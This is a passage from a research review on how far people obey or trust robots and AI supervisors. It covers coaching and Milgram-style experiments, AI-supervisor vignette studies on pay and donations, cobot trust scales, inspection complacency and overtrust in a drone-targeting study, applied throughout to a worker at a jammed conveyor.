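| Nao | 9.6 minutes, 28 images | 8.8 minutes, 29 images |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes, 32 images | 11.4 minutes, 42 images |
| Baxter | not tested | 7.8 minutes, 33 images |

In both studies participants complied for much longer with the human than with any robot, and the differences between the robots could be due to chance. The robots still had some influence. Civilians first asked to stop after about nine minutes of practice, and those with a robot coach went on to practise for roughly as long again. The robot may not account for all of that extra time, because some people might have continued without a coach and the researchers had no such group for comparison. Two participants with the modified Roomba ignored it and examined no more images.

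The human coach spoke only from the script, did not respond to questions outside it and made the same limited movements as the robots. In the Manitoba experiment, the actor's replies were more varied than the robot's and might have been more persuasive for that reason. Haring and colleagues removed most of that advantage, and the human coach still kept people practising for more than twice as long.

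The averages for civilians may be too low because the researchers left out seven people who did not finish within the hour, and people who keep obeying a coach are especially likely to run out of time. If most of the seven had the human coach, the true gap between human and robot is wider than the table shows.

Of the participants in these experiments, the cadets are the most like employees, since they live under a chain of command and had all completed basic military training. They gave the robots about as much time as the civilians did. Haring and colleagues conclude that people used to a hierarchy are probably no more compliant with a robot than civilians are, though they did not test the difference between the two studies statistically.

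The human coach's rank in the second study complicates this conclusion. She was a fourth-year cadet and most of the participants were in their first year, so she was senior to them in an organisation where the robots had no position. The cadets may have responded to her seniority. If so, the result is less reassuring for factories, because an employer can give a robot a position in the hierarchy by announcing that its instructions count as the supervisor's.

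Haring and colleagues offer another reason for the robots' weak influence. The experimenter had introduced the coaches as help with a difficult task, which gave them some delegated authority, but several participants complained afterwards that the feedback was not very useful. The coaches may have lost that authority by being unhelpful, and people tend to be less forgiving of machines that perform badly. A robot that had given a technician correct instructions for months would presumably have more influence than one that had given her unhelpful feedback for ten minutes.

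Participants in Haring's studies who gave in to the robot evidently did the work in earnest, rather than clicking through the images out of boredom to satisfy the coach. People were equally accurate whoever coached them, and cadets with the Nao spent longer on each image (18.5 seconds) than those with the human (14.1 seconds). Konrad Maj and colleagues in Poland also compared both obedience and efficiency under human and humanoid supervisors, in work published in 2025, according to SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*.

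Personality did not reliably predict who would comply. Among civilians, more conscientious people practised longer for a robot (a correlation of 0.37), but among cadets the correlation was 0.03. On this evidence, an employer could not use a personality test to identify the workers most likely to defer.

### A robot in Milgram's laboratory

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a shortened version of Milgram's electric-shock procedure, with a limit of 150 volts. A professor instructed 20 participants and a humanoid robot instructed another 20. In each group, 90% continued to the end.

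The result of 18 out of 20 in both groups is weaker evidence than it may seem that robots and professors have equal authority. On Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups, the difference would have been statistically significant only if 11 or fewer people had obeyed the robot. A gap as wide as the one in Manitoba would have met that threshold, but a gap of 20 percentage points would not.

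The procedure also has a ceiling effect, as it did in the same group's comparison of male and female professors. If a strong authority and a much weaker one can both get nearly everyone to 150 volts, they produce the same result. Milgram's full range of 450 volts might have shown a difference between the professor and the robot.

### Why the results differ

The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) also found equal obedience in an experiment with plenty of room for a difference. They gave people up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% completed all of them, whether the instructions came from a human on video chat or an animated character on a screen. The character was not a robot, and the human was not in the room, which may have weakened the human's authority. Even so, the result makes it hard to claim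 that a human always gets more obedience than a machine.

The type of task probably matters too. Someone renaming files for 80 minutes can reconsider with every file, and stopping leads only to an awkward conversation. Someone giving shocks makes ten decisions, each only slightly worse than the previous one. The participant is the one who suffers in the tedious tasks, while in the shock experiment it is supposedly someone next door. The technician at the conveyor would risk her own hand, and in that respect she resembles the file-renamers, who were more willing to refuse a robot than a human.

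Another difference may be how much participants had to rely on the institution behind the robot. A participant who trusts the university to prevent serious harm has the same reason to continue whether a professor or a robot gives the instruction. Renaming a file doesn't require that trust, so the experimenter's personal presence may matter more. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would also apply to factories, where workers rely on their employer to prevent serious harm.

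All of these experiments had a human researcher in the background, so they can't show how much authority a robot has by itself. A field study at the University of Technology Sydney comes closer. For *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams stationed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, as a guard at a building exit. About 60% of people followed its instructions, though nobody had told them it had any right to give orders. Passers-by could still reasonably suppose that somebody had put the robot there for a purpose, and obeying a guard at a door is usually little trouble.

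This missing comparison matters less for unsafe instructions at work, because a workplace robot always has the authority of the employer that deployed it. A robot that gets its authority from an institution is therefore the right thing to study. But a university that has just told people they may leave gives a robot much less authority than an employer does.

### Authority, punishment and appearance

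Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat at the University of Toronto found that a robot was less persuasive as an authority figure than as a helpful peer, according to the university's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*. In their experiment, a humanoid robot called Pepper tried to persuade each participant to change an answer during attention and memory tasks.

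In U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Saunderson distinguishes formal authority, which comes with a role such as being someone's boss, from real authority, which is control over decisions and rewards. In the experiment, the authoritative Pepper robot controlled small payments and penalties. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that in one scenario the robot persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women. Saunderson suggested that the men may have felt threatened by a robot in authority, but called this explanation speculative.

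Persuading someone to change an answer is different from getting her to act. In the decision rule for the conveyor, a robot's assurance lowers p, the worker's estimate of the danger, while a robot's ability to report or penalise her raises q × S, the expected harm from a reprisal. Workers could therefore believe an authoritative robot less than a friendly one and still obey it more, because they are afraid of it. Saunderson and Nejat measured belief, so their result is reassuring about overtrust but provides little evidence about fear.

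Other researchers have found that authority gives a robot more influence. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, reviews earlier work on compliance with robots and calls the results on authority mixed. In one experiment, by Sembroski and colleagues, people complied more with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, Hou and colleagues put each participant in a team with a human and a robot, and the teammate with authority had more influence, whether it was the human or the robot. Authority may well increase compliance with instructions but make advice less welcome, which would explain why these findings differ from the Toronto result, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

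Jois and Wagner, at Pennsylvania State University, had participants sort coloured chips under time pressure, and either a human or a robot punished them for sorting wrongly or too slowly. The punishment was an order to stop sorting for a fixed time or, in the physical version, restraint by a robotic exoskeleton. People made more mistakes when the robot threatened to punish them. McClurg interprets the experiment as showing that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish. For a worker near live machinery, the mistakes are probably the greater concern, because someone hurrying to avoid a penalty is less likely to notice that a lock is missing.

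Haring and colleagues added Baxter to test whether a robot's size matters, since people tend to defer to tall people. Cadets complied with it for no longer than with robots a fraction of its height. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) found a preference for the smaller of two robots. They told 44 students that an experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credits. A robotic service table, 95 centimetres tall for half of the students and 132 centimetres for the rest, then rolled in with a tablet and invited them to answer 300 questions.

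Most students picked up the tablet (17 of 22 with the short table, 15 of 22 with the tall one). The short-table group answered 133 questions on average and the tall-table group 81. The tall table also made students somewhat more uncomfortable. Both differences are right at the conventional limit of statistical significance (p = 0.05), so another sample could easily give a different result. Nobody had put the table in charge of anything, so the students were also doing a favour. They said they had agreed out of curiosity and a wish to help, which are not the usual reasons for obeying a supervisor.

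Looking human also seems to make little difference. The Nao did no better than the modified Roomba in either of Haring's studies, and most of the experiments in McClurg's review that varied human-likeness found no significant effect. But he notes that people in Agrawal and Williams's door experiment complied more often if they saw the guard as human-like. How aggressive the guard seemed made no significant difference.

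Being in the same room may matter slightly more than appearance. Half of Haring's civilians saw their coach on live video, and they went on practising for 700 seconds on average, compared with 936 seconds for those with the coach beside them. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand. The averages include people who had a human coach, so the effect may not be specific to robots. If it does hold for robots, a worker would find an instruction on a distant screen a little easier to ignore than the same instruction from a robot next to her.

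Choosing a smaller or less human-looking robot probably wouldn't make an employer's workers much more able to refuse unsafe instructions. Haring and colleagues suggest reminding people that refusing will not hurt the robot's feelings, but they did not test this. The reminder would do little for a worker who is mainly worried about how her supervisor will react.

### Wages, danger and expertise

The participants who renamed files faced no reprisal or loss from delay if they disobeyed, and no risk of injury if they obeyed, so these terms in the decision rule were all zero. With so little at stake, awkwardness or a sense of obligation could be enough to make them obey the robot, and for 46% of them it was.

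A job gives people more reason both to comply and to refuse. A worker who refuses may lose pay, a good shift or eventually her position, which should increase compliance. The small payments in the Pepper experiment were the closest any of these studies came to a wage, and no participant depended on them for a living. But a worker who obeys an unsafe instruction may be seriously injured, which should reduce compliance if she recognises the danger. The laboratory results can't show which effect is larger. Using the 46% as a forecast for a factory assumes that the two effects cancel out, and there is no reason why they should.

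Participants also had no special knowledge with which to judge whether the robot was wrong. They objected because they were bored or thought they had done enough. The technician, by contrast, would be objecting that the robot had made a factual error about the conveyor. Her knowledge might make refusal easier, as knowledge probably did for the nurses who recognised an overdose of Valium. Haring and colleagues deliberately left the robot's reliability and expertise out of their experiments, so the effect of either on compliance with a robot coach remains unmeasured.

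Finally, participants met the robot once, for an hour or two at most. Some may have obeyed because taking orders from a robot was a novelty, and others may have quit because they saw no reason to take it seriously. A technician who works beside the same robot every day will be used to it, and will have seen how often it is right and what happened to coworkers who ignored it.

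## Experiments with AI supervisors who control pay and evaluation

AI supervisors are software or robots that assign, instruct or evaluate workers in place of a human manager. Researchers who study them have tried to give them power over people's careers, which the robots in the obedience experiments lacked. Most of these researchers use vignette experiments, in which participants read about a workplace and say what they would do there. The job is imaginary, but participants know that the supervisor could withhold their next promotion.

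People in these experiments usually follow an AI supervisor somewhat less than a human one. However, the instructions concern salaries, donations and volunteering, so people may respond differently to an instruction about a machine.

### An instruction to cut a single parent's pay

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) ran four experiments with 1,701 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 491 people imagined being a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a salary cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 and was raising a two-year-old alone. The scenario deliberately left out how well Williams did the job.

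After each participant had proposed a cut, the supervisor sent a message saying that single parents are likely to miss more days, so the cut should be larger than average, at $4,151. The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior HR specialist, or CompNet, an AI program. Both had the same power over participants' performance evaluations, promotions and pay rises, and both judged participants partly on how much money they saved. The participant then made a final recommendation.

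Lanz and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the instruction:

adherence = (final choice − initial choice) / (supervisor's instruction − initial choice)

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the instruction, and 1 means she adopted it in full. Suppose she first proposes a cut of $1,151, which is $3,000 less than instructed, and then raises it to $1,871. She has moved $720 of the $3,000, so her adherence score is 0.24.

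That was the average under the AI supervisor. Under the human supervisor it was 0.31, which would have taken the same participant to $2,081, so the AI supervisor saves Jamie Williams $210 in this example. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.24 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random participant with the human supervisor would adhere more than a random participant with the AI about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

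These scores are hard to apply to the jammed conveyor. A participant can cut a salary part of the way, but a technician either reaches in or doesn't, so an average of 0.24 can't show how many people would carry out an all-or-nothing order. The experiment also had no group that received no instruction, so it can't rule out that some participants changed their answers simply because they saw a large number or had second thoughts.

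Lanz and colleagues also examined which participants responded most strongly to the type of supervisor. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides participants into similar subgroups and compares the two conditions within each. The most important trait was compliance without dissent, a general habit of obeying leaders completely. People who scored high on it showed a larger gap between the human and AI supervisors, as did older and more experienced participants and those who were optimistic about AI. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that workers who always obey a human supervisor won't necessarily be as obedient to a robot.

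### The version with money at stake

In the fourth experiment, 320 participants believed they were deciding a real person's earnings. The researchers paired them online and let each pair chat for a few seconds. Each participant then recommended a bonus of up to $1 for their partner, based on how well they expected the partner to do in a one-minute concentration task. Everyone received the same invented profile, which described the partner as an unemployed single parent with a child under three.

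The average bonus was supposedly 50 cents. After the participant recommended a bonus, the supervisor proposed 8 cents instead, explaining that "Single parents of young children are often tired or distracted." Adherence was 0.29 with the AI supervisor and 0.40 with the human supervisor (d = 0.29).

The gap therefore isn't just a result of imaginary stakes. But this version removed most of the employment relationship, since the supervisor was now a "survey instructor" with no stated power over the participant's evaluation or promotion. Participants could also earn up to 20 cents for predicting the partner's performance correctly, which gave them a reason to treat the message as information. Those who lowered the bonus may have believed the supervisor rather than obeyed. None of the four experiments combined real money with a supervisor who could punish a refusal.

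That weakness makes the experiment slightly more useful for the conveyor case, because the supervisor gave a forecast, which is closer to technical advice than the salary instruction was. Participants still gave the forecast less weight when it came from an AI.

### Perceived mind

Lanz and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived mind, the degree to which people think that someone or something can reason, plan and feel. In the first experiment, they asked participants to explain their decisions in writing, then used a language model to see which of four survey measures the explanations matched best. Perceived mind came first, with a correlation of 0.28, ahead of fear that the supervisor would take revenge. But participants had little reason to fear revenge from a fictional supervisor, so the result is weak evidence of how much fear matters in a real job.

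The second and third experiments tested the explanation by changing the descriptions of the supervisors, who now gave their instructions in voice messages. The table lists both sets of results in order of perceived mind.

| Supervisor | Experiment | Perceived mind | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with low computing power and no emotions | 2 | 2.47 | 0.27 |
| AI, no special description | 3 | 2.66 | 0.27 |
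| AI with high computing power and emotions | 2 | 3.29 | 0.27 |
| Human with little empathy and limited foresight | 3 | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| Human, no special description | 2 | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| Human with strong empathy and foresight | 3 | 5.06 | 0.42 |

Adherence, shown in the last column, is flat across the first four rows and then jumps, so it does not rise steadily with perceived mind. People may give a supervisor's instructions extra weight only above some threshold of perceived mind, which none of the AI supervisors reached. Or participants may have trusted a capable human manager more than any other supervisor. The low-mind human had trouble thinking things through as well as feeling compassion, which gives people an obvious reason to doubt that manager's instructions.

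The more advanced AI had a human name and a natural voice and, in the scenario, could feel emotions. Participants thought it had more of a mind than the basic AI, but they followed both to exactly the same extent.

### Worry about being judged

Another explanation is that people obey supervisors partly because they want to look good, and care less about how they look to software. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, tested this in six scenario experiments in China in which supervisors recommended good deeds, using the same adherence formula. In one scenario, the supervisor asked employees to volunteer for 416 hours a year, or a full working day every weekend. Average adherence was 0.67 when the request came from a human manager and 0.34 when it came from an algorithm. The difference was only just significant, and was no longer significant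 once the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI. Adherence was also higher for the human manager in other scenarios, about walking for charity and donating part of a bonus.

The third experiment is the most useful because it directly varied participants' worry about being evaluated. Participants had received a bonus of 10,000 yuan, and their supervisor recommended giving 5,600 yuan to earthquake relief. Half read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they said and did, including this donation, while the others read that the supervisor would evaluate only their work performance.

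When the donation counted towards the evaluation, adherence was 0.72 under the human supervisor and 0.50 under the AI. When it didn't count, average adherence across the two supervisors fell to 0.26, with no significant difference between them. Whether the donation counted therefore affected adherence more than whether the supervisor was a human or an AI. Even under the AI, adherence when the donation counted was about twice the average when it didn't.

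An employer could easily recreate that condition on a factory floor by having the robot log whether workers follow its instructions and send the log to a manager. The log would increase q, the chance of a reprisal in the decision rule from the first section, even if the worker cares little about the robot's evaluation of her.

Worry about being judged explains only part of the gap in adherence. In the second experiment, where a team member faced a family emergency, Xu and colleagues estimated that this worry accounted for 0.04 of a total difference of about 0.35. Overall perceived mind did not explain the gap in that experiment, which counts against Lanz and colleagues' explanation, although one component of perceived mind, the supervisor's ability to communicate, explained a small part.

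The two research groups also got different results for human-like AI. In the last of the Chinese experiments, adherence was 0.72 for a human, 0.62 for an AI called Archie that introduced itself in the first person, and 0.42 for an AI called CyBer that was described in the third person. Archie's name and friendly introduction apparently closed much of the gap with the human, but in the salary experiment a name, a voice and emotions made no difference. The reason could be how moral the request was. Lanz and colleagues cite earlier findings that people blame an AI more for wrongdoing if they think it has a mind, which could cancel out any extra influence when it asks for something discriminatory. A worker who doesn't realise that a robot's instruction is dangerous would have no wrongdoing to blame it for, so a friendly manner might well make her more compliant.

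Across the two sets of experiments, people followed AI supervisors less whether the request was good or bad. The lower adherence in the salary experiments is therefore weak evidence that people scrutinise an AI's instructions more carefully. They may just feel less pressure to do what it asks. In a factory, workers who feel that way would be more likely to ignore a robot, whether it wrongly tells them to reach into a conveyor or correctly tells them to fit a lock.

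Leib and colleagues (2024) found no gap. They gave people advice that encouraged dishonesty, which increased dishonest behavior by about 15% compared with no advice. Telling participants whether an AI or a human had written the advice made no difference. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results computationally, without new participants. The advice didn't come from a supervisor, so participants didn't have to worry about a boss's opinion. That fits the earthquake experiment, where the gap also disappeared once the supervisor no longer judged the choice.

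### Speaking up to an algorithm

If people worry less about an AI's opinion, they should also find it easier to criticise the AI. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, found this in three scenario studies, also in China. In one scenario from the first study, the participant operates production equipment at an electronics plant. Her superior, either an algorithm called Leaoid or a human team leader called Chen Ming, controls her workload, appraisal and salary. She thinks the superior's work process is unclear and inefficient, and has to decide whether to say so.

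On a scale from 1 to 9, willingness to speak up in the factory scenario averaged 7.04 for the algorithm and 6.49 for the human. Scenarios about drivers and sales staff gave similar differences. In the second study, people were more willing to criticise the algorithm than the human when the superior had a poor plan for dividing up work (7.15 against 6.26), but the difference was not significant when the problem was conflict within the team. Wang and colleagues suggest that people doubt an algorithm can do much about such conflict, and so see less point in raising it.

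The third study, with 453 participants, was designed to explain this result. Participants expected fairer treatment from the algorithm than from a human manager. They also reported more psychological safety (the belief that they could speak honestly without being punished), which was closely associated with willingness to speak.

A wrong statement about a conveyor's power supply would presumably count as a problem of the first kind, so the result is encouraging. But the participant in the factory scenario is complaining about inefficiency, which a manager under production pressure might be glad to hear, while a technician who refuses to reach in is asking for the line to stay stopped. The superior in the scenario had also just asked employees whether they were dissatisfied with anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found less psychological safety and a greater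 sense of threat under AI leaders. They think the invitation to comment may explain the difference, because people in those studies mostly just received commands. A robot that says "reach in and remove the carton" is also just giving a command, and it would be closer to Leaoid if it added "tell me if you can't see a lock".

### Reactions to criticism and low pay

A robot supervisor may also provoke hostility. In *When your boss is a robot*, Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) used a physically present robot. They told 179 students at an Asian university that the robot would lead a session on decisions in football. Each student worked with a partner who was secretly part of the research team. After a quiz and a simulation, the robot told the student that fewer than 3% of participants did so badly and that the student was dragging the team down.

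The students could then turn a knob to divert power from the robot. The researchers explained that the highest of the seven settings would put it into something like a coma. The average setting was 3.86. In a second experiment, 164 students watched the robot criticise their partner instead, and the average was 3.55.

Yam and colleagues tested whether a human-like robot would provoke more retaliation. Half of the students met a robot called Paul, which had an animated face and an American accent. The others met Robot 17,541, which had a blank screen and a mechanical voice. Students thought Paul was more able to think and plan. Those who credited the robot with more of this ability also felt it was more abusive, and those who felt more abused took more power away from it. On average, though, the human-like robot did not provoke noticeably more retaliation. The correlation between human-likeness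 and retaliation was close to zero in both experiments (0.01 and 0.07).

The experiments had no human supervisor for comparison, and the students could retaliate without penalty because an experimenter had given them the means. Still, the experiments show that people can be annoyed enough with a robot to act against it. Annoyance is a poor substitute for safety voice, because an annoyed worker may disobey correct instructions as well as incorrect ones.

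Another experiment suggests that low ratings from an AI may provoke less protest than harsh words from a robot. In the study, published in 2025, 382 people performed repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI gave lower performance ratings, which reduced wages by 40%, but workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. The explanation was that people reacted less emotionally to an evaluation from an AI. This complicates the hopeful reading of the research on speaking up, because people who feel less intimidated by an AI supervisor may also feel less indignation, which is one reason workers object.

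### From salaries to machinery

The participants who cut Jamie Williams's pay needed no special knowledge to see what was wrong, because the supervisor openly gave single parenthood as the reason. But a technician who hears from a machine that a conveyor is de-energised could easily take this for competent advice, because it sounds like a technical fact and the machine may be connected to the controller.

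This difference could shrink the gap between AI and human supervisors, or reverse it. Lanz and colleagues cite evidence that people accept predictions from AI more readily than decisions, and that their aversion to AI may be especially strong in moral matters. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Lee (2018) in which people trusted algorithms and human managers equally with mechanical tasks such as allocating work, but trusted algorithms less with hiring. If the technician sees isolating a machine as a mechanical task, she may not be particularly reluctant to believe a robot. She might even trust it more than a foreman who has only glanced at the line.

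Under the decision rule, a technician who fears reprisal less from a robot than from a foreman may still obey the robot where she would have refused the foreman, if she trusts its sensors enough. Suppose again that an injury would cost her $500,000, a delay $20 and a reprisal $20,000. These numbers and the probabilities that follow are invented, like those in the first section. When a foreman tells her to reach in, she puts the risk of injury at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a reprisal at 2%. Reaching in has an expected cost of $500 and objecting $420, so she objects. Now suppose that a robot gives the instruction and she puts the chance of a reprisal at only 1%, which lowers the expected cost of objecting to $220. If she also trusts the robot's sensors and lowers her estimate of the injury risk to 1 in 2,500, reaching in has an expected cost of $200, and she complies. If she lowers her estimate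 only to 1 in 2,000, the expected cost of reaching in is $250, and she still objects.

Nobody appears to have tested this by having an AI supervisor give both moral and technical instructions, or by varying whether its instructions are safe. The factory scenario by Wang and colleagues comes closest, but it involves no hazard. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) compares AI and human authority in an experiment on rule compliance. A useful experiment on machinery would have a foreman and a robot give trained technicians the same false all-clear about a harmless mock machine, and record who asks for a lock.

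Unlike the participants in the salary experiments, the technician would be risking her own hand. But if she doesn't see the danger, she won't feel even the moral discomfort that may have kept some of them from complying.

### Why imagined courage may exceed real courage

Participants who respond to a vignette by saying they would defy CompNet will not lose a promotion for it, and they can think of themselves as people who stand up for single parents. Xu and colleagues warn that the intentions they measured may not turn into behavior, partly because people like to give socially approved answers. In Hofling's hospital research, predicted and actual obedience were nearly opposite, which suggests how large the gap can be.

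In scenarios, people also don't have to notice the problem themselves. Wang and colleagues told participants that they had noticed a flaw in the work process and were torn about mentioning it, whereas about half of Hofling's nurses failed to see the problem. Average willingness to speak was well above the midpoint of the scale even under human managers, which seems high for employees whose boss controls their salary. Participants also had time to reflect, with no line stopped behind them and no colleagues watching.

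Participants may overstate their courage more towards AI supervisors than towards human ones, which would bias the comparison. Most people have seen a manager lose his temper and can easily imagine it when reading a scenario, but fewer have had software lower their rating without explanation, so they may underestimate what an AI supervisor could do to them. If an employee has already lost a shift because of such a rating, her fear of the robot might be closer to her fear of a foreman.

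As in the robot experiments, each participant dealt with the supervisor only once. Lanz and colleagues cite early evidence that people's aversion to AI weakens over time, especially if the system is human-like. A technician who has followed a robot's instructions every day for a year may therefore no longer share these participants' reluctance to comply.

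## Trust in collaborative robots and robot advisers

Most research on trust in collaborative robots is about whether people feel safe beside a moving arm. The technician at the jammed conveyor has to judge whether the robot's statement about the power supply is true. She has to notice that the lock is missing and then trust her own doubt over the robot's assurance. Experiments in which people check a robot's work or take its advice suggest that she could fail at either step, even if she is trying hard and feels responsible for the result.

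### What trust questionnaires measure

Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2015), in *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration*, designed a questionnaire to measure trust in industrial robots. They first had two robot arms hand steel pipes to 21 people at Cranfield University, almost all of them new to robots, and then interviewed them. All 21 talked about how the robots moved, 20 about the reliability of the robots and their grippers, and 17 about their own safety, mainly the worry that an arm would hit them. Only six mentioned faith that somebody had programmed the robot correctly.

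The researchers turned these themes into 24 statements and tested them with 155 people at two universities, 99 of whom had no experience with robots or automation. After a statistical analysis, they kept ten statements in three groups.

| Part of the questionnaire | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and pick-up speed | 2 | "The way the robot moved made me uncomfortable" |
| Safe cooperation | 4 | "I was comfortable the robot would not hurt me" |
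| Reliability of robot and gripper | 4 | "I knew the gripper would not drop the components" |

Each of the ten answers scores from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 10 to 50. The average answers in the trials add up to about 41. Charalambous and colleagues advise employers to treat a score below 25 as a possible sign of distrust and one close to 50 as a possible sign of complacency. But a worker whose cobot has never dropped a part may have good reason to give it 50.

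None of the ten statements is about whether the robot tells the truth. The researchers dropped the closest of the original 24, "I had faith that the robot had been programmed correctly". The omission makes sense for a machine that only hands over pipes, but an employer can't use the score to predict who would believe a false all-clear. A technician who trusts the arm completely might still ask for a lock, and one who flinches whenever it moves might believe everything on its screen.

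Studies from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) used a more general scale by K. E. Schaefer. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists some of its items, in which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be, for example, reliable or unresponsive. Haney, Ammons and Choi adapted ten items for a virtual reality experiment, reported in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*. The 56 participants had all worked in manufacturing, warehousing or stockrooms, for three years on average, but only nine had worked with robots. They picked up virtual objects across a table from a simulated robot arm. When the arm moved three times as fast, average fear rose from 1.18 to 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, while trust fell only from 90.5 to 89.2 out of 100.

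The same researchers found a similar pattern with a warehouse vehicle. In Haney, Ammons and Choi's *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, fear reached 1.29 when the robot moved at top speed on a curved path around a shelf, and stayed below 1.1 in every other condition. Average trust was again above 90. The two papers give identical figures for participants' ages, experience and sex, so they probably describe the same 56 people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

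People with some factory or warehouse experience can evidently become comfortable near a robot very quickly. In both experiments, trust rose from one trial to the next. However, only one of the ten trust items concerned whether the robot would provide appropriate information. A worker who rated that item 0 and the other nine 90 would still score 81 out of 100 and appear to trust the robot.

Researchers have also tried to measure trust without asking people about it. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* recorded brain activity, skin conductance, breathing and eye activity in 50 people during a game. Such signals might show when a worker is uneasy about a robot. They would be less useful for detecting overtrust, because a technician who wrongly believes that a conveyor has no power is presumably calm.

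### When a cobot visibly fails

People lose a lot of trust in a cobot when they watch it fail. In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) put 39 people in a virtual warehouse, where they pulled a lever to make a cobot fetch a package. The sample was young and highly educated, and 36 did not work in production. Each person did six tasks in random order. The cobot worked in two, its gripper failed in two, and it knocked over a shelf in two. After a failure, participants had to climb a staircase and fetch the package themselves.

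Trust in the cobot averaged 4.04 on a scale from 1 to 6 after the tasks that went well and 2.71 after the failures, a very large effect (d = 1.53). Trust was lower after the shelf toppled than after the gripper broke. In half of the failures, a screen told participants what had happened and what to do next, but this recovered only a small part of the lost trust. After the gripper failure, trust averaged 2.93 with the message and 2.79 without it. After the shelf fell, the averages were 2.76 and 2.35.

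Trust seems harder to repair after repeated mistakes. Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 240 people each worked with a robot that made mistakes at set points. The robot responded with strategies such as apologies, denials, explanations and promises to be more trustworthy. After three mistakes, none of these restored participants' trust.

This loss of trust is good for the technician's safety, because if she has caught the robot in three mistakes, she will probably look for the lock herself. Repairing her trust could put her in more danger, since an apology makes a robot more persuasive without correcting the fault. An honest explanation of the fault avoids this problem if it tells her when to expect the next one.

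But these experiments have an important limitation when applied to the conveyor. In the virtual warehouse, the cobot stopped working after each failure, so participants never had to choose whether to rely on it again. They reported less trust, but the experiment did not test whether they would have refused the cobot's next instruction.

### Checking a robot's work

Workers who are supposed to check a robot may look in the right place and still miss its mistake. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with 42 students in Berlin who searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. An industrial robot arm called Panda moved over trays of boards and appeared to photograph them, but it inspected nothing. One group believed they were double-checking Panda's results and saw red marks that the researchers had placed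 on the defects it had supposedly found. The other group worked alone, without marks.

People working alone and people working after the robot Panda searched the same 320 images, which contained 96 defects. Panda made no errors in the first three quarters of the session but missed five defects in the last quarter. People working alone found 4.23 of these five on average, while people working after Panda found 3.30 and so missed more than twice as many.

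The difference is moderate (r = 0.29), and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. Cymek and colleagues report p = 0.029, which appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted the direction of the effect. Still, the result comes from only 42 students and five defects, so it needs replication.

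The second group appeared to work as hard as the first. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person had looked. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, took about equally long, and reported similar effort and sense of responsibility. The formal comparison of effort left out the last quarter of the session, when the misses occurred, but the averages for that quarter were similar too. Cymek and colleagues think that people working after the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. The red marks may also have drawn their attention away from the rest of the board.

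Experienced operators can make the same kind of mistake. Cymek and colleagues cite research by Sarter and colleagues (2007) on airline cockpits, in which most of the pilots looked at the display showing the active automatic flight mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. A technician could similarly glance at the disconnect switch, as her training requires, and not notice that the lock is missing.

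This problem also occurs with human partners. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people checked chemical products less often after learning that the human checker before them was nearly always right, and they missed more defects. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found no such drop in effort when the partner was moderately reliable, and that people sometimes work harder to make up for a poor one. If the same holds for robots, workers will be least prepared for mistakes by the most reliable robots.

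### Advice that contradicts a first impression

A worker who has noticed a problem may drop her objection when a robot disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. After the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, participants chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

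| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

These are percentages of cases, not people. Each participant made 12 decisions and could hold firm in some and yield in others, so the online result does not mean that two-thirds of participants gave in and the rest held out. When the robot agreed with them, participants kept their first answer about 98% of the time, so they were not just changing their minds at random.

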